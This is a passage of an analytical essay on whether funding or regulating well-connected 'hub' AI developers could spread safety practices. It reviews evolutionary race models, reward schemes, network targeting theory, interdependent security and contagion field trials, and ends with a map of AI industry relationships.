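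The payoffs help explain why. At p_r = 0.3, a safe developer earns about 1.01 against a safe rival and 2.04 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 0.68 and 0.90 against the same rivals. The committed player is therefore spreading a strategy that is already more profitable against either kind of rival.

Unsafe development can survive without this player because hubs have so many neighbours. An unsafe hub with 30 unsafe neighbours earns 27 points, while a safe player with two unsafe neighbours earns about 4. The small player copies the hub because the hub's total is higher, even though the small player earns more per race. The hub seldom has a neighbour who earns more than it does, so it rarely has anyone to copy. A safe hub with the same 30 unsafe neighbours would earn about 61 points, so making the largest hub always develop safely gives its neighbours a safe and more profitable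 example to copy.

*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (2023) reports an effect from almost as few players. Three cooperators placed on hubs among 2,500 players led to about 2,000 cooperators. Players in that model could also change which game they played, though they rarely did so in the setting that produced this result. Neither result is much evidence about the short AI race, where each developer has a strong incentive to be unsafe.

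When the risk is low, spreading safety so easily can leave developers worse off. In the long race at p_r = 0.1, developers would earn about 13% less if all of them were safe than if all were unsafe, yet one committed hub can still convert them. In the short race at the same risk, the loss would be about a quarter, but unsafe development fell more gradually as Cimpeanu and colleagues converted the hubs, and many other players kept their speed.

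They treat this lost innovation as a real harm, since advanced AI might help with problems such as disease. The loss is easy to accept if unsafe development also endangers the public, but harder if the precautions achieve little. A regulator would need to know both the length of the race and the risk to tell which case applies.

### How well does the model fit AI developers?

The simulation results depend on many small players being linked to the hubs. At the frontier, a handful of laboratories compete directly with one another. Suppose there are five, each racing the other four, with the short-race payoffs above. If one laboratory is safe, it earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2, while each of the others earns 75.6 + 3 × 38.25 = 190.35. Even if four are safe, each of them earns 154.8 and the unsafe one earns 302.4. No laboratory would copy a safe rival for its success, and none is a hub because all have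 four links.

The model may therefore fit a wide market of smaller developers better than the frontier. Adding competitors who all race one another doesn't solve the problem either. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma zone grows with the number of participants, because an unsafe one becomes more likely to win.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran races in which language models played two to five competing companies. They found no single effect of group size in the races with three to five players, and the patterns differed between models. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would reason.

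Another simplification is that players are always safe or always unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, note that earlier models, including the 2022 one, often leave out strategies that respond to a rival's last move. They had 338 people play a related race in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, and the winner received a prize of 100 but could lose everything in a setback.

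In the experiment, the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The planned comparison showed no significant difference in unsafe choices between 60% and 90%. In the model's short race on a complete network, that increase would move players from the dilemma zone to the compliance zone, although the experiment used different payoffs.

A rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe more often, although the strength of this evidence depended on the statistical model. Both findings are associations from exploratory analyses and don't establish causation.

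If companies behave like this, a safe hub could influence its rivals directly, without having to out-earn them. But safety also slows the hub down, and if its rivals don't follow, it falls behind and comes under pressure to abandon safety. Cimpeanu and colleagues rule this out by making the hub's commitment permanent. They expect strategies that respond to rivals to make little difference in a short race, at least where links are even, because Han and colleagues found that adding one to such a race did not change the outcome. A developer that started safe and then copied its rival lost the lead to an unsafe opponent in the first round, before it could respond.

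A hub's attitude to risk might also matter. *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) found that the risk preferences of well-connected players had the strongest effect on cooperation. When those players were risk-averse, defectors had more trouble displacing them and cooperation spread more easily. Choosing hubs that are already cautious might be more effective than choosing them only for their number of links, though this model isn't about AI races either.

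Newer simulations also give mixed evidence on whether hubs help. In *NetworkGames* (2025), language-model agents with assigned personalities played cooperation games. Giving the best-connected 10% a pro-social personality raised cooperation to about 67% among 100 agents and 62% among 300, well above a uniform baseline. But in its comparison of network types, networks with hubs had less cooperation than regular networks, the opposite of what Cimpeanu and colleagues found. Targeting hubs can therefore raise cooperation even if networks with hubs otherwise have less of it than regular ones.

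The race model also restricts players to copying their competitors, although a developer might copy safety practices from other firms, such as members of the same industry association. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) used one scale-free network for earning payoffs and another for copying, and found that changing how much hubs link to other hubs in these networks could hinder cooperation.

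The winner-takes-all assumption is just as important, since the prize makes up almost all the payoffs in the short race. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most models of AI development make this assumption, although shared safety tests or profit-sharing agreements could weaken it. Recent work has not settled how networks would change such a race. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence between symmetric players, and notes that the real race may include more companies and states.

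Finally, the experiments leave out the cost of converting hubs. In the worked example, becoming safe would reduce the hub's income from 1,521 to 546. Even if all 30 neighbours became safe, the hub would earn 1,530 but could earn 2,268 by going back to unsafe development. A funder or regulator would have to make up that difference, or otherwise stop the hub from going back, for as long as the race lasted.

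## Does a fixed budget buy more when it is spent on hubs?

Making hubs safe costs nothing in the AI race model, so the model can't show whether hubs are a good use of money. Cimpeanu, Santos and Han (2023), in *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation*, modelled spending by having an outside investor reward cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma. They varied the size of the reward and the rule for who received it, without fixing a budget, and recorded the level of cooperation and the investor's total spending.

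### Paying cooperators on a network

The players were on two kinds of network with hubs and had four links each on average. Networks grown by Barabási and Albert's rule had little clustering, while those grown by forming triangles were highly clustered. Half the players cooperated at the start, and the temptation to defect was 1.8. In each round, the players added up their points, the investor topped up the score of every cooperator who qualified, and then the players decided whom to copy. In one version, 5,000 players always copied their highest-scoring neighbour. In another, 2,000 players used the imitation rule from the first section, which involves chance.

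The investor followed one of three rules:

- Under the population rule, every cooperator gets the reward whenever the share of cooperators in the whole population is at or below a threshold.
- Under the neighbourhood rule, a cooperator gets it when the share of cooperators among its own neighbours is at or below a threshold.
- Under the degree rule, a cooperator gets it if it has enough links, measured as a fraction of the largest hub's.

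Paying small rewards to many cooperators could lead to less cooperation than paying none. With deterministic copying this happened mostly on the network with little clustering, but with random copying it happened on both networks. The example of two linked hubs suggests why. The defecting hub there switched to cooperating only after it had almost nobody left to exploit. A small reward can keep a few of a defecting hub's neighbours cooperating, and each of them gives the hub 1.8 points a round. With seven such neighbours the hub earns 12.6 points, more than a cooperating hub with 12 cooperating neighbours. In many of these runs cooperation rose and fell in cycles while the investor kept paying.

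Paying only the well-connected cooperators avoided this harm, but only very large rewards changed much. Suppose a defecting hub has 60 cooperating neighbours and earns 108 points. If a cooperating hub linked to it earns 20, the investor has to add more than 88 points to the cooperator's earnings before the defector will copy it. Few players qualify, so total spending need not be enormous, but it is hard to predict from the size of the reward.

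An earlier version of the work, *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* (Cimpeanu, Han and Santos, 2019), used only deterministic copying. On the network with little clustering, most clusters had already settled on cooperation, and rewards to hubs didn't reach the remaining defectors, who survived around players with few links. When the investor lowered the cutoff to about a tenth of the largest hub's links and paid small or medium rewards, cooperation could fall, so the degree rule is safe only if the cutoff is high enough. For highly clustered networks, the 2019 paper recommends small rewards with a cutoff of about 0.6, but then contradicts this by reporting that cutoffs above the minimum achieve nothing without extremely large rewards. The 2023 results fit the second statement better.

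Both papers conclude that ignoring poorly connected players makes the spending unprofitable or even futile, whatever the level of clustering. In the 2023 simulations, near-full cooperation required large rewards and a rule that reached players at every level of the network. With random copying, the neighbourhood rule achieved this most cheaply, but it did the most damage when the investor set it badly. It also needs far more information than the degree rule, and Cimpeanu and colleagues left the cost of gathering that information out of their totals.

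With random copying, high clustering cut the cost of the most efficient schemes by at least a factor of ten, whatever level of cooperation the investor wanted. With deterministic copying, the cheapest policy on the highly clustered network was to wait until cooperation had nearly collapsed and then pay all the remaining cooperators, because very small payments to them could restart cooperation.

One result favours hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues combined the neighbourhood rule with a degree cutoff of 0.05, which removed the risk of harm and, on highly clustered networks, cost less than either rule alone. They describe the cutoff as leaving out the bottom 5% of players, but if it is a fraction of the largest hub's links, as in the 2019 paper, it leaves out far more. Barabási and Albert's rule produces a largest hub of about 140 links among 5,000 players, which would put the cutoff at seven links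 and almost nine players in ten below it. On that reading, the scheme paid only well-connected cooperators whose neighbours were defecting.

These schemes pay only players who already cooperate, so a careless hub gets nothing and changes only if it sees a neighbour doing better. A real funder could offer a careless laboratory money to change, but the simulations didn't include that option.

### Complements and substitutes

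So far the players have copied one another. Companies can also work out their best level of safety effort, which may depend on what their partners and rivals are doing. Two companies' efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one raises the return on the other's, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that return. When efforts are substitutes, each company is tempted to rely on the other's.

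Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2017), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, worked out how a planner should divide a budget in each case. Player i chooses an effort a_i and receives

a_i × (v_i + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j) − ½ a_i²

where v_i is the return on effort that doesn't depend on anyone else, g_ij is the strength of the link between i and j, and φ is the strength of the spillover. Efforts are complements if φ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. The last term is the cost of effort. The player's best choice is

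a_i = v_i + φ Σ_j g_ij a_j

The planner moves first and can change each player's v_i, for example with a subsidy, to maximize the players' total payoff. Changing one player's v_i by y costs y², so a change of 10 for one player costs 100, while a change of 1 for each of ten players costs 10 in total.

When players' actions are complements and the budget is large, the best plan changes each v_i in proportion to player i's eigenvector centrality. A player's centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' centralities, so it is high when the player has many neighbours or very central ones.

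Consider a star, in which one hub has links to 20 outer players who have no other links. Give the hub a score of √20, about 4.47, and each outer player a score of 1. The hub's neighbours have scores that add up to 20, which is √20 times its own. An outer player's only neighbour scores √20, which is √20 times 1. The scores therefore fit the definition. Since costs are squared, spending is in the ratio of 20 for the hub to 1 for each outer player, so the hub gets half the budget and each outer player gets 2.5%. (The paper assumes that a network's eigenvalues, the multipliers like √20, are all different. Some of the star's are equal, but not the largest or the smallest, which are the ones that matter with a large budget.)

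Half the budget is a large share for one of 21 players, but it is far from all of it. The table shows the results of spending a budget of 40 in four ways, with φ = 0.1 and every v_i starting at zero. In that case the rule holds for a budget of any size.

| How the planner spends the budget | Total payoff | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Half on the hub, 2.5% on each outer player | 65.5 | 44.3 |
| Equally on all 21 players | 49.4 | 43.1 |
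| All on the hub | 37.5 | 23.7 |
| All on one outer player | 20.9 | 8.7 |

If all the money goes to one player, the hub is a much better choice than an outer player. But splitting the money equally among the players works better than spending it all on the hub, because the first few units of change in each player cost much less than the last.

A safety funder would probably care more about total effort than about the companies' payoffs, and an equal spread produces almost as much total effort as the eigenvector plan. Galeotti and colleagues note that a planner who wants the most total effort should instead use Bonacich centrality, which here measures how much total effort rises when one player's v_i rises by 1. In the star, it is 3.75 for the hub and 1.375 for each outer player. A plan based on these scores gives the hub 27% of the budget and brings total effort to 45.6.

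The answer changes if the cost is linear, meaning every unit of change costs the same. Galeotti and colleagues prove that the planner should then spend the whole budget on a single player. In the star, that player is the hub, and total effort is about two and a half times what splitting the budget equally would produce.

The answer therefore depends largely on how fast costs rise within one company. The paper gives a reason to expect squared costs. If many people in an organisation must each choose whether to adopt a practice, the cheapest to persuade are those nearly indifferent, and each further person costs more. But a testing programme that is useless until it is complete has the opposite pattern, and would favour concentration even more than linear costs do. A unit of change may also cost more at a large laboratory than at a start-up, though in the model it costs the same at both.

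The eigenvector rule also works only with a large budget. With a small one, the best plan depends heavily on the returns that players start with. The budget has to be larger still if the network consists of two weakly connected communities, because each offers the planner a similar opportunity. If developers in one country had few links to those in another, a ranking of hubs across both countries could be a poor guide to spending a modest grant.

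### When others can free-ride on the hub

With substitutes, a rise in one player's effort leads its neighbours to cut theirs, so raising both at once would waste money. The plan that maximises total payoff therefore pushes the hub and the outer players in opposite directions. In the star, the planner could raise the hub's v by 4.47 and lower each outer player's by 1, or lower the hub's by 4.47 and raise each outer player's by 1. If everyone starts with the same positive return, the second option is better, so the planner should discourage the hub and encourage everyone else.

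This is a poor guide to safety policy, because it makes some players less careful in order to raise everyone's combined payoff. With a large budget, it would also push some efforts below zero, which is impossible outside the model. But we can use the same equations to work out how total effort changes when a funder supports only the hub. Suppose φ is −0.1 and everyone is already making some effort. Raising the hub's v by 1 raises its effort by 1.25. Each of the 20 outer players responds by cutting its own effort by 0.125, or 2.5 altogether, so total effort falls by 1.25. Raising one outer player's v by 1 instead would increase total effort by 1.125.

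The hub was a good target before because 20 players respond to it, and it is a bad target here for the same reason. If the spillover weakens to φ = −0.05, the push leaves total effort unchanged, and if φ is closer to zero, the push increases total effort.

However, less effort does not always mean less safety. In one example from Galeotti and colleagues, people collect information and share it with their neighbours. Their efforts are substitutes, because people have less reason to look for information their neighbours have already found. If a large laboratory publishes a good set of tests and 20 smaller firms stop writing their own, the firms may do less work and still test their models better than before.

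### Tipping the rest with a few firms

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a case where a temporary payment to one firm can be enough. Two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags that passengers check in with them, but neither can screen bags that arrive from the other airline. The example uses unrealistically high risks to keep the arithmetic simple. An airline that does not screen has a 0.2 probability of losing a plane to one of its own bags and a 0.1 probability of passing on a bag that destroys the other airline's plane. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185.

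Screening costs each airline 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200 and is worth the money. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because one time in ten a bag transferred from that airline would destroy the plane anyway. So each airline wants to screen only if the other does. Both airlines might therefore keep screening, or neither might start, even though each has an expected loss of 280 when neither screens and pays only 185 when both do.

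Suppose neither airline screens. If a funder offers one of them a subsidy of slightly more than 5, it starts screening, and the other follows without payment. The funder can then stop paying, because each airline prefers to screen as long as the other does. In the short AI race, by contrast, a safe hub would always gain by going back to unsafe development. Fining airlines the same amount for not screening would also work, and would cost the funder nothing if both complied.

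These airlines are identical, so it makes no difference which one gets the subsidy. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to firms that differ. In its example, airline 3 passes on a dangerous bag with a probability of 0.5, and the bag is equally likely to reach airline 1 or airline 2. Airlines 1 and 2 pass on a dangerous bag with a probability of only 0.1, and screening costs each of them 85. The loss from a bomb is again 1,000, and each has a 0.1 chance of a bomb from its own bags.

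When nobody else screens, screening is worth 71.25 to airline 1. If airline 2 starts, that value rises to 75, which is still less than the cost. If airline 3 starts instead, it rises to at least 90, and airlines 1 and 2 both begin to screen. Subsidizing airline 3 would therefore lead all three to screen, while subsidizing airline 2 would not change what airline 1 does. If airlines 1 and 2 had somewhat different costs, the airlines could start screening one at a time, each making it worthwhile for the next.

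Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* also proves a more general result. If the risk from each firm is equally likely to fall on any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the firms that impose the most risk on others, and this group is also the cheapest. This supports concentrating the budget, but on the firms that pass on the most risk. A developer with three partners and very poor security could matter more than one with 200 partners and good security.

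Tipping works only if the practice costs a firm no more than the firm expects to lose from its own accidents. Airlines 1 and 2 would therefore pay at most 100 for screening, however careful everyone else becomes. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because much of the harm from an unsafe system could fall on the public, leaving the developer's own expected loss small. Making developers liable for the harm they cause others would raise that expected loss. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that an airline in their example would pay up to 300 for screening if it were liable for damage to the other, compared with 200 if it were not, though they warn that tracing the cause of a loss can be slow and expensive.

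Spending on only a few firms may also leave too much risk elsewhere. A computer virus can spread from any infected machine to all the rest, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane. Suppose a machine has 50 unprotected neighbours, each with a 10% chance of infecting it. Protecting it is then worth about 0.5% of what it would be worth in isolation, because it will almost certainly catch the virus from a neighbour anyway. Protecting ten of the neighbours raises this only to about 1.5%. An AI accident might resemble the virus if a disaster at any one developer led governments to shut down all of them. Making a handful of developers safe would then do little to change the incentives of the others, unless most of the risk came from that handful.

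### Which safety practices are complements?

Security measures against theft are probably complements when several companies hold copies of the same model. A thief needs only one copy, so a cloud provider's precautions are worth much less if the developer is careless. Once the weakest holder improves, the others have more reason to protect their own copies. Airlines face the same problem with bags. The budget should therefore go first to the company most likely to leak the model.

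Published safety research is closer to a substitute. Heal and Kunreuther put some research and development in this category because a firm has less reason to solve a problem that another firm may solve first, unless being first brings an advantage such as a patent. They treat vaccination similarly, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people is in little danger. A filter built into a model may likewise lead the companies that use the model to decide they don't need their own. Funding a hub for this work can still be sensible, but the benefit comes from other companies using what the hub produces, and a funder shouldn't expect them to match the hub's effort.

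Safeguards against deliberate misuse work more like a visible burglar alarm. A burglar who sees the alarm may go to the house next door, so the neighbours have more reason to buy one too. If a large AI provider blocks criminals, some will move to smaller providers, which may then decide that monitoring is worth the cost. The safeguards are complements in the economic sense, but the hub encourages smaller providers to adopt them by shifting misuse onto those providers.

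Slow testing before release is harder to classify as a complement or a substitute, and the payoffs from the AI race show that the classification alone doesn't determine whether a developer will adopt it. In the short race with a 50% risk of losing everything, a developer gains 36.45 points by being unsafe if its rival is unsafe, and 24.6 if its rival is safe. Safety is therefore a complement, but a developer that calculates its own payoff will stay unsafe however many rivals are safe. In the long race with a 30% risk, a developer gains 1.14 points by being safe if its rival is unsafe, and 0.33 if its rival is safe. Safety is a substitute in this race, but the developer is better off being safe in both cases, so one that did the calculation would need no subsidy.

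## Do others follow when a hub adopts a demanding practice?

In the AI race model, a developer can change its behavior after looking at a single rival. Real companies may adopt an expensive precaution only after several others have. If so, a single hub connected to hundreds of firms could adopt the precaution without any of them following.

### One contact or several

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion simple if contact with one source can be enough to pass it on, and complex if it takes contact with two or more. Football scores and colds spread by simple contagion. The distinction depends on the number of sources, not the number of meetings. If each meeting with a sick colleague carries a 10% risk of infection, ten meetings raise the risk to 65%, whereas a complex contagion does not spread through repeated meetings with a single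 adopter.

Centola and Macy argue that costly, risky or controversial behaviour is often complex. It may become cheaper or more worthwhile as others join in, people may doubt that it works until several colleagues use it, and the first to try it may look odd. (They also mention the excitement of crowds, which matters more for protests than for software testing.)

An adoption threshold is the number or share of its contacts that must adopt a practice before a developer does, and the difference between the two is large for hubs. Suppose 20 small developers watch one large developer and nobody else. If each needs to see two adopters, none will follow the large one, because each has only one contact. If each needs to see half its contacts adopt, all 20 will follow as soon as the large one adopts. Under the same rule, the large developer adopts only after ten of the small ones have. Centola and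 Macy give the example of a well-connected manager who hears about an innovation early but adopts it late, because most of the manager's contacts have not yet adopted it.

A complex contagion also has trouble spreading from one cluster to another. If people adopt a behaviour only after two of their contacts have, a single link between clusters isn't enough to spread it. In a ring where everyone has links to the two nearest people on each side, the behaviour needs three links to start spreading in a distant neighbourhood. Two of them convert the first person there, and the third, with that person's help, converts the second. If people need *n* adopting contacts, it takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 links, so people who need four contacts require ten links.

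Hubs did not solve this problem in Centola and Macy's simulations. On a clustered scale-free network of 40,000 players who each needed two adopting contacts, randomly rewiring about one link in a thousand stopped almost every cascade. On a grid without hubs, stopping them took about one link in ten. Most players on the scale-free network had few links, so their neighbourhoods had no extra links to make up for those lost to rewiring. Centola and Macy conclude that a hub can spread a complex contagion to the small players around it only if it can compel them to adopt.

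The contrast is weaker if people sometimes adopt before reaching their threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that links to distant parts of a network then speed up threshold-based contagion too. Centola and Macy found no such benefit when they added randomness, but adopters in their model could also drop the behaviour.

### Large cascades without hubs

Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, simulated populations of 10,000 in which one person adopts first. Each of the others adopts once about 18%, on average, of the people who influence them have adopted. At that threshold, someone influenced by five people adopts after one of them does, but someone influenced by six adopts only after two do.

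A large cascade needs enough easily persuaded people, linked to one another, to carry the behaviour across the network. If the network has them, almost anyone can start a cascade. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dryness of the wood, not on the spark.

The best-connected tenth of the population usually started cascades only slightly larger than average. This was true in networks where they influenced about six people each, compared with an average of three. They mattered more where conditions only just allowed cascades. In networks where influence was very uneven, and one person might influence 119 others, their cascades could be over ten times the average size. But cascades in those networks were generally less successful than in even ones, because easily persuaded people had fewer links to pass the behaviour on.

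Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Influence on that scale may be less rare among companies, since an AI supplier can have hundreds of partners, but only if those partners treat the supplier as an example. The cascades Watts and Dodds modeled also start from a single adopter, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if ten hubs adopted a practice at once.

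### Seeding the hubs of a hub-centred network

Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, simulated networks of 100 people with an average of seven links each and an adoption threshold of 15%. When the ten best-connected people adopted first, everyone on a random network eventually followed, but only slightly more than half of the people on a strongly hub-centred network with the same number of links ended up adopting. When the ten first adopters were chosen at random instead, adoption differed much less between the two networks.

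The hub-centred network was probably more extreme than those in the race model. Hsiao and Christakis controlled how concentrated the links were with a parameter that produces a random network at 0, and here they set it to 2. The parameter appears to be the power to which the attachment rule raises each node's number of links. If so, Barabási and Albert's rule corresponds to 1. With a power of 2, the incumbent with six links in the earlier example would attract 78% of newcomers instead of 60%.

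Hsiao and Christakis then varied the concentration and the threshold. At thresholds of 30% or more, nothing spread, since a person with seven links would need three adopting contacts when only a tenth of the population had started. At lower thresholds, concentration made hub seeding less effective, and more so for more demanding practices. In their regression, one extra unit of concentration lowered final adoption by about 11 percentage points at a threshold of 10% and by about 21 at a threshold of 20%.

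A funder also needs to know whether hubs still beat random seeds. A second regression covers the difference in adoption between the two methods. For a threshold t, one extra unit of concentration changes the hubs' advantage by

0.183 − 1.491t

which is zero when t is about 12%.

| Adoption threshold | Change in the hubs' advantage per unit of concentration |
|---|---|
| 10% | +3 percentage points |
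| 15% | −4 |
| 20% | −12 |
| 25% | −19 |

Above 12%, hubs lose some of their advantage as links become more concentrated. Their remaining advantage over random seeds could still be large, but the published table omits the constant needed to calculate where it reaches zero.

In the same regression, however, raising the threshold by 10 percentage points with concentration held at 1 increases hubs' advantage over random seeds by about 16 points. Higher thresholds reduce that advantage only when concentration is above about 2.1. So on a network like Barabási and Albert's, hubs' advantage may be larger for a demanding practice than for an easy one. All these figures are rough because they come from fitting straight lines to a process that can jump suddenly from failure to success.

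Hsiao and Christakis found that concentration made hubs less likely to link to one another and, beyond a low level, reduced clustering. This could help explain why concentration does harm, since seeded hubs then reach many small players who have too few links among themselves to reinforce one another. It can't fully explain the harm at a threshold of 15%, where anyone with six or fewer links adopts after seeing a single adopter, so a small player still holding out at the end has no adopting contacts. The explanation fits higher thresholds better.

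### Chlorine and vitamins in Honduras

The paper's field evidence comes from an earlier trial in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants, reported by Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*. They gave 5% of the people in a village either multivitamins or chlorine for purifying water. Depending on the village, the recipients were the people named most often as contacts, people picked at random, or friends of people picked at random. The last method finds well-connected people without a map of the network, because someone with many friends is more likely to be named by one of them.

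Each seed received four tickets to give to other villagers, who could exchange them for the same product at a local shop. Anyone who did so got four more tickets to pass on. The table shows the share of available tickets that villagers redeemed.

| Seeds | Vitamins | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Friends of random villagers | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

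Vitamins were the easy practice, because villagers already thought well of them and only had to swallow them. Chlorine was familiar as a laundry product, but villagers had to learn a procedure with several steps to treat drinking water with it. Hubs did worst with the vitamins, while the differences with chlorine were small enough to be due to chance.

The tickets limit what we can conclude about hubs, because a person with 20 friends could hand out no more of them than a person with four. This removed the most obvious advantage of having many friends. A villager also needed only one friend with a ticket to get the product, so even the chlorine trial was not a clean test of complex contagion.

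Hsiao and Christakis estimated how concentrated the links were in the villages where the most-named people had been the seeds, nine villages for each product. Where estimated concentration was higher, chlorine uptake was lower and vitamin uptake was slightly higher, though the vitamin result was mainly due to one village. The advantage of seeding hubs over seeding randomly chosen people also fell with concentration for chlorine and rose for vitamins.

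Nine villages are a very small sample for studying networks. Hsiao and Christakis point to the more than 1,200 individuals in the data, but everyone in a village shares the same network, so the extra people add little information about networks. The chlorine result did hold when they controlled separately for village size and for the tendency of well-connected people to link to each other. They inferred, rather than measured, chlorine's higher threshold because fewer people took it up, although Kim and colleagues had chosen the two products with such a contrast in mind.

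The measure of concentration used for the villages may be reversed. Hsiao and Christakis fitted a power law, x^(−α), to the number of links and read a larger α as more concentration. But a larger α makes hubs rarer. At α = 2, people with 20 links are a quarter as common as people with 10, and at α = 3 they are an eighth as common. Unless the researchers reversed the scale without mentioning it, the villages with low chlorine uptake had less concentrated networks, and the field data would count against their argument. The simulations don't have this problem, because a setting of 0 there gives a random network. I would put much more weight on the simulations than on the villages.

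### Farmers in Malawi

A trial in Malawi gives more support to starting with well-connected people. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues had government advisers train two farmers in each of 200 villages in pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Digging the pits is hard work at first, but yields rose by 44% for trained farmers who used them. Almost nobody in these villages had used the method before.

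The villages differed only in how the two farmers were chosen. In one group, the advisers picked them as usual. In the others, the researchers ran simulations to find the best pair. If farmers need to hear from two others, the best pair is two central people who share contacts. If one is enough, the second farmer should be elsewhere in the village. A cheaper version used house locations instead of a map of who talks to whom.

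| The two trained farmers | Average links of each | Villages where anyone else had adopted by year three |
|---|---|---|
| Both central | 17 and 13 | 85% |
| One central, one less so | 17 and 7 | 73% |
| Chosen by location | 9 and 6 | 73% |
| Chosen by advisers | 13 and 10 | 54% |

The gap between 85% and 54% is unlikely to be chance, but the gap between 85% and 73% could be. Few farmers adopted anywhere. The share reached about 11% in the third year with two central seeds and 7.5% with the advisers' choices, a difference that could also be chance. The farmers chosen by location had fewer links than those the advisers chose, yet their villages did better, so the number of links doesn't fully explain the results.

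Shared contacts between seeds seem to have helped. With two central seeds, 18% of households had links to both, compared with 6% when one seed was less central. Farmers with links to both seeds were more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than farmers with a link to one, as complex contagion would predict. Beaman and colleagues compare this with a theoretical result by Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi that for simple contagion, a few extra random seeds can beat careful targeting, given enough time and conversation. The Malawi trial had no villages with random seeds, so it can't show how many extra random seeds would have matched the central pair.

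A hub that has been trained in a practice may still not adopt it, which leaves others no example to follow. Only 30% of the trained farmers used pit planting in the first year, even though they were offered a small gift for doing so. Similarly, a funder could pay for a laboratory's safety training and find that the laboratory doesn't put it into practice.

### Friends of random people

In villages, the most popular people are often friends with each other. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, argue that seeding them can therefore waste effort on one crowded part of the network. Hsiao and Christakis's simulations had the opposite problem, with too few links between hubs. Both could be right, since overlapping seeds help only when people need two contacts before they adopt a practice.

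Airoldi and Christakis tested selecting friends of random people on a larger scale, with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. A 22-month programme of home visits taught families about maternal and child health. The researchers varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and afterwards measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices across each village.

Choosing friends worked better than choosing at random for 34 of the 117 outcomes. For these, it reduced the share of households that needed to receive the programme by a modest 7.4% on average. The trial didn't test giving the programme to the best-connected households, so it doesn't show how well choosing hubs would have worked.

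In the village study, knowledge spread more readily than practices, and things that were easier to adopt spread better to untreated households. Treating a larger share of the village helped practices spread more than it helped knowledge spread. This suggests that a budget for a demanding practice shouldn't be divided among many separate groups with one adopter in each.

### Which safety practices are demanding?

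A warning about a newly discovered attack on AI models should spread fairly easily, because a developer needs to hear it from only one credible source and checking for the weakness takes little effort. Free test questions and templates for safety reports are similar. A hub can spread these quickly, but so can a few other companies, so it may not be worth paying much extra to start with the hub.

Delaying a release for a month of testing is closer to pit planting, because the burden comes first and others may doubt the benefit. Investors might see a delay as weakness if one company does it, but as normal practice if four do. Companies would probably also need to see several others turn away profitable customers or pay for very strong security before doing the same.

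Some practices have an easy part and a demanding part. If a large laboratory publishes its testing software, other developers can learn to use it without much trouble, but holding back a product that fails the test is harder. The Honduran results suggest that knowledge of how to run the tests would spread further than willingness to hold back a product, so a count of companies that run the tests could overstate how many act on the results.

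### How far do villages resemble the AI industry?

The village trials could make copying look easier than it is for companies whose precautions mainly protect the public. Villagers who purify their water benefit even if their neighbours don't, and a farmer's maize grows no worse when a neighbour changes methods. But a developer that delays a release can lose sales to a rival that doesn't. In the short AI race, safety was never the better choice for a developer, however many of its rivals were safe.

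On the other hand, companies depend less on personal contact than villagers do. They can read a rival's published policy, hire its former staff or follow an industry standard. Hsiao and Christakis note that behaviour can also spread between actors in similar positions who have no direct link, though their simulations leave this out. AI companies' behaviour after the leading developers made safety pledges is more direct evidence than any village study.

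The leading laboratories also form a different kind of network, in which each one sees what all the others do. Suppose each of the five competing laboratories from the race example will adopt a costly practice once half of its rivals have. If a funder persuades one laboratory, each of the others sees one adopter among its four rivals, and none follows. If the funder persuades two, no matter which two, each of the remaining three sees two adopters among its four rivals, and all three follow.

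## Which organisations are the hubs of the AI industry, and what does counting links miss?

A funder who wants to start with the hubs of the AI industry can draw several different lists of them from the map that Cen and colleagues published in November 2026, because the company with the most links doesn't lead on every measure of influence.

### Building the map

Cen and colleagues searched Google for documents about each of 36 model providers, one month at a time, from November 2022 to October 2026. They combined each provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then ran a language model on each of more than 13,000 documents twice, recording every relationship it found between two organisations.

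The researchers merged different names for the same organisation and removed individual people, relationships that had ended, and organisations with fewer than three records. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail and one had the wrong status. They couldn't check the other four against their sources.

The total of 37,472 includes some relationships many times, because Cen and colleagues merged duplicate reports only if they fell in the same month. Documents report an investment link between Microsoft and OpenAI in 48 different months, a partnership link in 47 and a supply link in 39, so this pair accounts for at least 134 of the total. A relationship that stays in the news therefore gets more weight than an equally important one that gets little coverage.

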